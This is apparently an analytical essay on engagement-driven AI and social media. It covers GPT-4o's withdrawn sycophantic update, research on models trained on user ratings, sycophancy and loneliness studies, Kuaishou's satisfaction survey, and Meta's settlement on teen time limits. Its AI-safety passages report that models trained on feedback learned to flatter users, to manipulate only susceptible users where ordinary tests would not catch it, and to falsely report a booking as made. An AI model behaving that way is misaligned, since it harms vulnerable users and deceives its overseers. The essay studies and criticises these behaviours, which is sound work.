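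The researchers then tested such replies in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who got the most effective replies sent up to 14 times as many messages as people who got an ordinary farewell. They stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. People who got such replies also said they would be more likely to quit the app, especially if the replies were needy or coercive.

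A company that trained on conversation length would therefore reward these replies, while one that trained on whether users came back over several months might penalize the worst of them. This somewhat supports retention as the better target. But participants in the experiments only said they would quit, and they were strangers in a single chat, with less reason to stay than someone who has been attached to a character for a year. The audit also doesn't show where the replies came from. A company may have trained its model on engagement or written clinginess into a character's instructions, or the model may have learned the style from romantic fiction.

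### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, far more than any companion app. In April of that year, its developer, OpenAI, released an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), is the fullest account of the decision and draws on interviews that they and their colleagues conducted with more than 40 current and former employees.

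OpenAI trains its chat models with many reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

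A small model shows how a modest change in the rewards can have such a large effect. Suppose every reply is either candid or flattering. Let p₀ be the share of flattering replies before training, p the share afterwards, and Δ the amount by which flattering replies outscore candid ones. A common form of reinforcement learning raises the average reward while penalizing the model for drifting from where it started. It maximizes

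pΔ − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

where β is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = e^(Δ/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀)

so training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(Δ/β). Now suppose the main signal scores candid replies 0.2 higher, thumbs-up data scores flattering replies 0.4 higher, and the reward is a weighted average of the two. If 10% of replies were flattering to begin with and β is 0.05, the results are as follows.

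| Weight on thumbs-up data | Score advantage of flattery (Δ) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 0.2% |
| 20% | −0.08 | 2% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 73% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. But because the effect is exponential, doubling the weight from 20% to 40% makes flattery about nine times as common, and an engineer who saw no problem at 20% might not expect one at 40%.

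Engineers made many versions of the update, each in a slightly different way, kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate of daily or weekly return had become an important measure for the product team.

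HH also had to pass what the company calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI's managers then had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions. They launched HH, which reached all users on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

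That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's post describes the restored version only as having "more balanced responses".

The two accounts also differ on the warning and the cause. OpenAI writes that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team never raised the matter formally, but in the employees' version the managers had a much more specific warning. The reporters write that OpenAI's teams found one cause,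 too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, while OpenAI's post attributes the problem to a combination of changes.

Neither account describes return visits as part of the reward. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up data, then selected HH partly on return rates. Selection could keep a flattering model only because training had produced one. How much the return rate mattered to the decision is unclear, since users also preferred HH and the managers might have launched it on that result alone.

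The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI says the results it examines in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the test could partly have repeated the error in the reward. People with no incentive to earn thumbs-up did notice the problem, but their only evidence against the test results was an impression.

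OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good, and that it has added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic developed such a test in 2022, according to the Times.

### What a model can learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) demonstrated the danger of training on user feedback about five months before HH. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models in roles such as therapist, booking assistant and adviser, using reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned harmful ways of pleasing users. For example, a booking assistant told users that it had made a reservation when the booking system had returned an error.

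Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, and a manipulative reply raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers other users' ratings by 0.3. Manipulating everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.3 = −0.284, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so training would encourage it. A language model can identify these users from what they write. An evaluator who tests the model with ordinary conversations would therefore see no manipulation.

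Williams and colleagues tried two remedies: mixing standard safety training into the process and having another language model filter out bad replies. Both helped in some settings but made things worse in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

These experiments show that training on ratings can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The users were language models with susceptibility written into their descriptions, and real people may rate less predictably. Companies also combine user feedback with other rewards, as OpenAI did. The experiments did not include return visits. If manipulation made a susceptible user come back more often, training on returns would reward it in the same way, but a return comes much later than a rating and is harder to connect to a particular reply.

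Rare harms are also a problem for A/B tests. After releasing its GPT-5 model in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't show that the chatbot caused anyone's condition, since some of its users would have been ill anyway.

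But if an update doubled the first figure and everyone newly affected stopped using ChatGPT, the return rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points, and a gain of 0.1 points among other users would more than offset that. If the people affected came back more often instead, the return rate would rise and the update would count as a success despite the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back daily, for many hours at a time. They found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths.

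One of the people who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew, so HH cannot explain his case. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, observes that AI companies tend to treat the most extreme cases as individual tragedies. That is partly right, because fifty cases without a comparison group can't show how much ChatGPT raised anyone's risk. But they do show what kinds of conversation OpenAI's measurements had missed. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

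### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

HH suggests that flattery brings people back, but its recipe differed from the other candidates' in several ways, so something else may have been the cause. Cheng, Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared how 11 leading models and people replied to requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user had described deceiving someone.

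In two experiments, 1,604 participants were randomly assigned to get advice from a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. Some discussed a conflict from their own lives. Participants who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

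This is the clearest evidence that the same property of a chatbot can make people want to return and make its advice worse for them. But the researchers measured willingness to return rather than actual visits, and a person may be right to refuse to back down in a quarrel. People might also tire of flattery after a month, as many ChatGPT users did within a weekend. Still, a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would also have missed the problem, because those rose too.

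Other tests look for such behaviour in the models themselves. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran, Nguyen and colleagues gave 14 models from five companies 660 prompts designed to draw out manipulative habits. One category, "user retention", covers attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. Meta's Llama 3 70B did this in 97% of the relevant conversations. Many of those prompts invite the behaviour, for instance by asking for companionship, so the figure doesn't show how often it occurs in everyday use. A model may also reply warmly to a lonely person without having been trained on retention.

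Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that leading models were sycophantic in 58% of cases on mathematical and medical questions. The study, *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025), counted as sycophantic any case in which a model changed its answer after the user objected. Models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases, which is usually what the user would want, and made the harmful change, from right to wrong, in about 15%.

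Companies have since replaced all the models used in these tests, and the replacements can be better. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better and gave more specific advice, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that it did markedly better in simulated crises. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5 still faltered when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

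Some users found the safer model colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Their complaint resembles the objection to removing beauty filters, since adults may reasonably want a warm chatbot. OpenAI later let users choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid". Letting users choose a tone is easier to defend than making every user's chatbot more flattering without telling them, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell when agreement has become harmful.

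### Heavy use and loneliness

None of these tests followed people for long enough to see how chatbots affected their lives, but a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT did. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, in which 981 people agreed to use ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

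People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialized less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Chatting for hours may leave less time for friends, but lonely people may also chat for longer, and something else, such as losing a job, could cause both the loneliness and the heavy use.

The random assignment supports causal conclusions about voices and topics, but the effects were small and mixed. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but tended to reduce their dependence. The two voices at first seemed to do better than text, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that voice made no difference, which oversimplifies the findings.

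Every participant used ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether it makes people lonelier than they would otherwise be. The study could also have missed modest effects. With about 327 people using each of the three modes, a comparison between two modes could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, by the rule n = 16/d². Detecting an effect as small as that of quitting Facebook, 0.09 standard deviations, would take roughly 2,000 people per group.

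The study still led OpenAI's safety researchers to consider prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed until August 2025, after reports of severe harm to some users. The evidence was weak, but a gentle reminder is easy to add and remove, and OpenAI could have tested it in a randomized trial, which would also have produced better evidence about heavy use.

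### What OpenAI says it is aiming for

OpenAI announced the break reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025). The company wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left "having done what you came for". It said it also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

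In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the message, Turley wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

The August statement and the October goal are compatible. Someone who asks one question and leaves counts as a daily active user, as does someone who talks for three hours, so a company can pursue the goal while ignoring time spent. Much of the growth could also come from new users. But the goal set a number and a deadline for getting people to return, and OpenAI has no comparable public target for the better outcome it had named, whether people did what they came for. A version like HH, which people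 came back to more often, would have helped meet the October goal.

Advertising has since given OpenAI another reason to want frequent visits. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and its cheapest paid plan. A $20 monthly subscription brings in the same amount however often the subscriber visits, but advertising revenue can rise with each visit. OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers and repeated that it does not optimize for time spent. It also has a reason to keep conversations short that the operator of a video feed lacks, because longer conversations cost more to compute. That cost matters less if each extra message can carry an advertisement.

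On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). It demands documents on advertising and on user engagement and retention, among other subjects. The Wall Street Journal's report, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, also lists model sycophancy. Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026) gives the number of states as 42, while Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms*, says "several". OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

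A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't imply that the company broke the law. These documents could show how much weight managers gave to return rates and whether engineers ever made user returns part of a reward, which the public accounts of HH leave unclear.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner in order to maximize engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on October 14. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The HH episode supports part of these allegations, since OpenAI did release an overly agreeable model that people returned to more often. But it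 doesn't show that OpenAI made the model agreeable for that purpose, and the company's quick withdrawal of the model is evidence against this.

In reply, OpenAI told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that nearly nine in ten teenage ChatGPT users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Instagram's average is about three times as long, according to Meta's own milestones. The ChatGPT figure makes it unlikely that most teenagers use the chatbot compulsively, but an average can hide a troubled minority. If 5% of teenagers spent two hours a day on ChatGPT and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

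The company's case for tracking return visits is strongest for this kind of use. A student who gets wrong answers in chemistry will find out from the teacher, and can switch to a rival chatbot without leaving any friends behind, so students who keep coming back probably find the answers useful. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send more messages a day the longer they have used ChatGPT. This may be because they keep discovering new uses for it, because some of them are growing dependent, or because the people who found it least useful have already left.

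The case is weaker for personal advice, which OpenAI says became much more common in the year before the HH update. Nobody grades advice about a quarrel with a sister, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the advice that left them less willing to make up. Even with practical questions, users can return because the last answer failed, as they did when they ran extra searches on Bing. Someone who comes back the next morning because ChatGPT's fix for their spreadsheet didn't work counts as a daily active user on both days.

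## Measuring wellbeing directly, or limiting the target

One response to the gap between usage and benefit is to measure benefit more directly and include that measure in the objective. For example, OpenAI could ask ChatGPT users whether they came back because the last answer failed. Another response is to leave the objective alone and restrict what a company may do to pursue it, such as by capping how long a teenager can use an app each day.

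Let R be the usage that engineers expect from a ranking, S the satisfaction they expect users to report, and λ the weight they give to S. In symbols:

Better measure: choose the ranking with the highest R + λS.

Limit: choose the ranking with the highest R, and cut the user off after 120 minutes.

A video that people watch and then resent can lose points through S. A time limit takes no points from any video.

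### Predicting everyone's answer from a few

A platform that ranks by survey answers first asks a small random sample of users about particular items. Facebook, for instance, has asked people whether a post was worth their time. Engineers train a model on the answers as they would on clicks. The model can then estimate how any user, including the vast majority who never saw a survey, would answer about any post. Engineers include this estimate in the ranking score and choose how much weight to give it.

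Suppose a video's score is its expected watch time in seconds plus λ times the chance that the user would call it satisfying. Video A has an expected watch time of 40 seconds and a 30% chance of being called satisfying, and video B has 30 seconds and 70%. With λ = 20, A scores 46 and B scores 44, so A ranks first, as it would on watch time alone. With λ = 40, A scores 52 and B scores 58, so B ranks first. A stays first at any weight below 25, so a company can truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction even when satisfaction has very little effect on the ranking.

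Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarize already used predicted survey answers of this kind. The predictions are weak, probably in part because a single tap on a survey is a noisy record of what someone thought. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2, at which the top 1% of items by predicted answer would average only 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on real answers. Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied between subjects, such as cats and politics.

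Weak predictions can still improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another Facebook model predicted who would click the small X that hides a post. Using it in ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

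### One video or the whole evening

All these questions concern single items. Ben could truthfully say that each of his sixty videos was worth a minute and still regret the hour. To learn about the hour, a company has to ask about his experience as a whole, but his answer is harder to train on because it covers all sixty videos at once. Return visits are hard to train on for the same reason. Companies therefore mostly use questions about single items to rank content and questions about overall experience to evaluate changes.

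Questions about a single session fall in between. Some platforms show them at the start of the next session, so people who don't return, like Chloe, never see them.

Survey answers about overall experience hardly change when a platform does. After Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. An internal document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". When Instagram hid like counts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, and general wellbeing did not change.

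One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". A company can reduce how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages and measure the reduction with a survey, but it will struggle to show that it made those teenagers happier in general. Meta applied this principle in a continuing survey that asked people whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other specific problems in the past seven days. Nobody asked Ben whether he had stayed up later than he meant to, but a survey could easily include that question.

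### Kuaishou's questionnaire

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of a survey inside a ranking model. It describes EASQ, a system from Kuaishou, the company behind RLUR. The app shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under some videos, with the answers Satisfied, Dissatisfied and Uncertain. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

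The question appears with about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it tap on it. Out of a million views, about 5,000 include the question and fewer than 100 produce an answer, while all million produce a watch time. If engineers simply mixed the two kinds of data, the answers would have almost no influence on the gradient.

EASQ uses separate parameters to learn from questionnaire answers. Engineers use a technique called low-rank adaptation to attach a small add-on to the main network. If a layer of the main network is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it has 1,000,000 parameters. An add-on made from two 1,000 × 8 matrices has only 16,000, so it can learn from much less data. A separate branch uses the add-on to predict satisfaction. The questionnaire answers train the add-on and this branch but can't change the main network through them. The main network can use what the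 add-on has learned, but training on watch time and clicks can't overwrite it.

The branch learns from pairs. If a user was satisfied with video i and dissatisfied with video j, and the branch gives them scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the loss is

L = −log[1/(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))]

With the scores the wrong way round, at 0.2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.85. With the scores swapped it is 0.55, so training moves them towards the right order. Another loss, adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, then pushes the main network itself to favour the satisfying video. The push weakens once the main network prefers that video more strongly than the branch does. The total is

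L(total) = L(behaviour) + λ₁L(questionnaire) + λ₂L(alignment)

so Kuaishou has added satisfaction to the behavioural objective without removing anything from it.

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the service, on a random 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Change compared with the existing system | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |
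| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

This is good evidence that fewer than 100 answers per million views are enough to change a feed, and that people liked the individual videos slightly better. It is much weaker evidence that they were better off. The test measured success with the same question used in training, as OpenAI's did with thumbs-up. The answers came from the few people who respond to questionnaires, and nobody rated a video they had skipped in the first few seconds. Watch time rose by about half a percent, which could mean that people chose to watch more because the videos were better, or that the feed became harder to stop watching. A week is also too short for anyone to quit because of the change.

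Before the test, the team compared the answers with behaviour to check whether they meant anything. People had been more active than usual on videos they called satisfying, and less active on those they called dissatisfying. This is a reasonable way to rule out random tapping. But the team asked people because behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction, and this check would have made a question look bad if its answers often contradicted behaviour.

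### Which questions survive

A company can word a survey question about a video in hundreds of ways, but it will keep only a few of them. Staff from several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-run retention. Others did not, depending on the wording. If a company favours retention in its launch reviews, it will tend to keep the wordings whose results correlate with retention. The surveys will then fail to correct for retention in the cases where it differs from wellbeing.

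Cunningham's formula for ranking by retention shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. A survey answer whose correlation with retentiveness is ρₛ, and whose correlation with predicted engagement is γ, gets the weight

b = (ρₛ − γρₑ)/(1 − γ²)

where ρₑ is the correlation between engagement and retentiveness. Suppose ρₑ is 0.3 and γ is 0.4 for both of two candidate questions. The company asks some people, right after a video, whether it was entertaining, and their answers have a correlation of 0.25 with retentiveness. It asks others the next morning whether they are glad they watched, and those answers have a correlation of 0.12.

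The entertainment question gets a weight of (0.25 − 0.12)/0.84 = 0.15, and the morning-after question gets (0.12 − 0.12)/0.84 = 0. People come back slightly more for videos they are glad about, but engagement already accounts for all of that, so the company learns nothing about retention from the morning-after question and has no commercial reason to keep asking it. If the correlation between that question and retention had been 0.05, the weight would have been −0.08, and the best ranking for retention would have ranked videos lower for leaving people glad.

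The correlations are invented, and companies don't publish the questions they drop, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence even for the milder claim that survey-based ranking raises retention. Teams also select questions for other reasons. Participants described testing wordings until they found one that matched an existing measure of quality, sometimes because an innocuous question can justify demoting content that would otherwise be awkward to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Demoting content based on those answers did reduce usage, and Facebook then weakened the demotion until sessions stopped falling.

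A decent reply to the worry about selection is that companies are willing to use a survey because it agrees with retention. Kuaishou deployed EASQ, but it might well have shelved a system that made people more satisfied and reduced watch time by 1%, and a survey can't protect users if no company uses it. A survey chosen for its agreement with retention can also do good beyond keeping users, as when a company demotes clickbait to retain people and their news improves as well. Surveys also give earlier warning, since a dissatisfied tap arrives within a minute and the departure it predicts may take a year. Even a survey that agreed perfectly with long-run retention would be a better target than clicks.

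I think the reply justifies using such surveys, but it doesn't show that they measure anything retention misses. To show that, a company would have to report cases in which the two measures diverged. If satisfaction rose, retention fell, and managers launched the change anyway, the survey was contributing something retention did not. A researcher could also choose the survey question before looking at any retention data, then test whether the answers predict something outside the app, such as sleep, among people with the same usage.

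An experiment would be better still. Engineers could tune two rankings, one with the survey term and one without, to give equal retention. A month later, they could ask both groups of users, including those who had quit, how they felt about the time they had spent. By the earlier sample-size rule, 1,600 answers per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. EASQ's results can't settle the matter, because satisfaction, watch time and retention all rose together.

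### Guardrails, comparison groups, defaults and caps

Limits don't require anyone to turn wellbeing into a number that a model can maximize. A guardrail metric restricts the engineers, who may raise usage however they like as long as, say, complaints about unwanted messages don't rise. A long-running comparison group doesn't restrict anyone by itself, but it can show harm that accumulates too slowly for any single guardrail to detect. A company could make it binding by promising in advance to undo a year of changes if the people kept on the old version turned out to be clearly more satisfied.

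Defaults and caps act on users. A default is the setting people get if they do nothing, and it can have a large effect. An internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, compared two ways of offering hidden like counts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did. When it was already on, 35% left it on, nearly fifty times as many, and 65% turned it off. Neither the 0.72% nor the 35% alone shows how many people wanted the feature, and some of the 35% may never have noticed the setting. In other Meta documents from the same case, young users said they found it overwhelming to change their notification settings.

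A cap is a maximum that the user can't change. Until recently, no large American platform had a court-enforceable cap for teenagers.

### The Meta settlement

On August 26, 2026, eight days after the states' trial began in Oakland, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. The same day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, which a court can enforce like any other order. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts only 29 states in the federal approval. Other states had sued in their own courts, and each receives its first payment only after its own judgment is in place.

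The federal judgment took effect on August 27, but most of the changes are still to come. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and until late February 2027 to add the daily limit and the night block, so there are no results to judge yet.

According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. Some reports give a figure of about $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. Most of the money is due over ten years. The maximum works out to about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.7% of Meta's advertising revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. The product changes could easily cost Meta more than the payments.

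The terms get stricter if Meta's competitors accept similar ones.

| Limit for users aged 13 to 17 | Agreed now | If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour on each, two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of the commitment | Five years | Ten years |

The apps must also interrupt a teenager after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day. Unlike the original Take a Break, these pauses will be on by default. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how well they work for the heaviest users.

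Notifications stop from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays between August 15 and June 15, with exceptions for security notices and, during school hours, for messages. This part of the settlement affects retention most directly, because Meta will have fewer chances to bring a teenager back with an alert.

Minnesota calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes it as a default that only a parent can lift. Few parents are likely to do so, since fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*. The same inertia that made optional safety tools nearly useless will now keep the limit in place for most teenagers. Some will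 look for ways around it, and the Daily Journal reports that the judge worried about back doors in the parental controls. Meta has agreed to look for teenagers' second accounts and to combine the time spent on both.

The easiest way around a limit on one app is to open another. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers do this when they reach a limit. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Spangler (2026) reports in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* that researchers also think the deal will be effective only if the other companies join.

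The states have a financial reason to bring Meta's rivals under the same limits, since about $5 billion of Meta's money depends on it. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a corporation paying state officials to impose particular rules on its rivals. A month after Meta's settlement, TikTok settled with Alabama on similar-looking terms, agreeing to pay $116.2 million and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. The arrangement may well spread the limits faster than lawsuits would. It also lets officials gain from one set of rules, which Meta helped to write, whether or not those rules work.

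### The ranking objective under a two-hour limit

Suppose Instagram would show a teenager 360 short videos in three hours. Under the two-hour limit, she sees only the first 240. The limit adds no term to the ranking model's score, so nothing makes the model choose different videos for those two hours. Meta also doesn't have to change the model's training loss or the metrics it uses to decide which version to launch.

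The limit may never apply to most teenagers. If 10 out of 100 teenagers use Instagram for three hours a day and the other 90 use it for half an hour, the average is 45 minutes, close to the 46 in Meta's milestones for all users. A two-hour limit would take an hour a day from each of the 10 and lower the average to 39 minutes. But if engineers keep launching whatever adds time, they can make up the whole loss by raising the other 90 from 30 minutes to about 37, without breaking the limit.

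That hour could still matter a lot to the 10. Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems were concentrated in a minority of adults. If teenagers are similar, a limit on heavy use reaches many of those who most need it. Such a limit also doesn't require anyone to agree on what wellbeing is or to detect an effect of 0.002 standard deviations.

The two-hour limit restricts retention even less than it restricts time spent. Someone who reaches it every night and comes back every morning has perfect retention. It also doesn't restrict the number of visits, so a user could make 120 one-minute visits a day. The limit may make each minute more valuable to Meta, which could respond by showing more advertisements per minute or by offering more of what the limit excludes, namely messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer. PPC Land points out that the video exemption gives Meta a reason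 to steer teenagers towards long videos. The settlement forbids padding short videos to reach 22 minutes, and it bars Meta from suggesting a long video to someone who has just run out of time.

In Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, called the agreement a significant milestone but objected that "it allows Meta to define harm". He compared the limit to a daily allowance of alcohol or cigarettes. This criticism is fair if the feed itself is harmful, because two hours is still too much. It fits less well if the main harm is lost sleep and unfinished homework, which depend on the hours of use.

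The settlement lets teenagers choose a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, and Meta must remind them of the choice every 90 days. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that EU users have had such an option for years with no measurable gain in young people's satisfaction or wellbeing. That may be because few people switch, or because chronological feeds are not much better, as the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggested.

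*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, proposes something between the two. By default, platforms could personalize a feed only with preferences that users have expressly stated. Engineers could still train for engagement, but without the record of pauses and late-night taps that makes the training so effective. The proposal goes further than a time limit because it would change what people see in their first minute, as well as stopping them after two hours.

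### Addictive-feed laws and European action

Some legislatures have tried to regulate feeds directly. California's SB 976 restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. In a federal complaint of November 2025, Meta (2025) argued that the restrictions violate the First Amendment because its services help people find and share information on all kinds of subjects. Google also sued. On August 5, 2026, in litigation over California's rules for minors, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land. A higher court could still disagree, so other states can't yet be sure how far they may go. The consent judgment largely avoids this problem because Meta agreed to its terms.

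EPIC writes that a growing number of states already impose many of the duties in the settlement by law. New Mexico instead sued Meta separately, and on August 6 a judge there ordered the company to pay $567 million and cap under-18 accounts at 90 hours a month. The cap averages three hours a day, but it would also allow ten hours a day for nine days, so it seems poorly suited to protecting sleep.

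The European Commission has acted against design more directly. On July 10, 2026, it issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook breach the EU's Digital Services Act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendation. Meta can contest the findings before any final decision. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which is around $14 billion at Meta's current rate of advertising revenue. The American settlement will cost Meta roughly the same amount over ten years.

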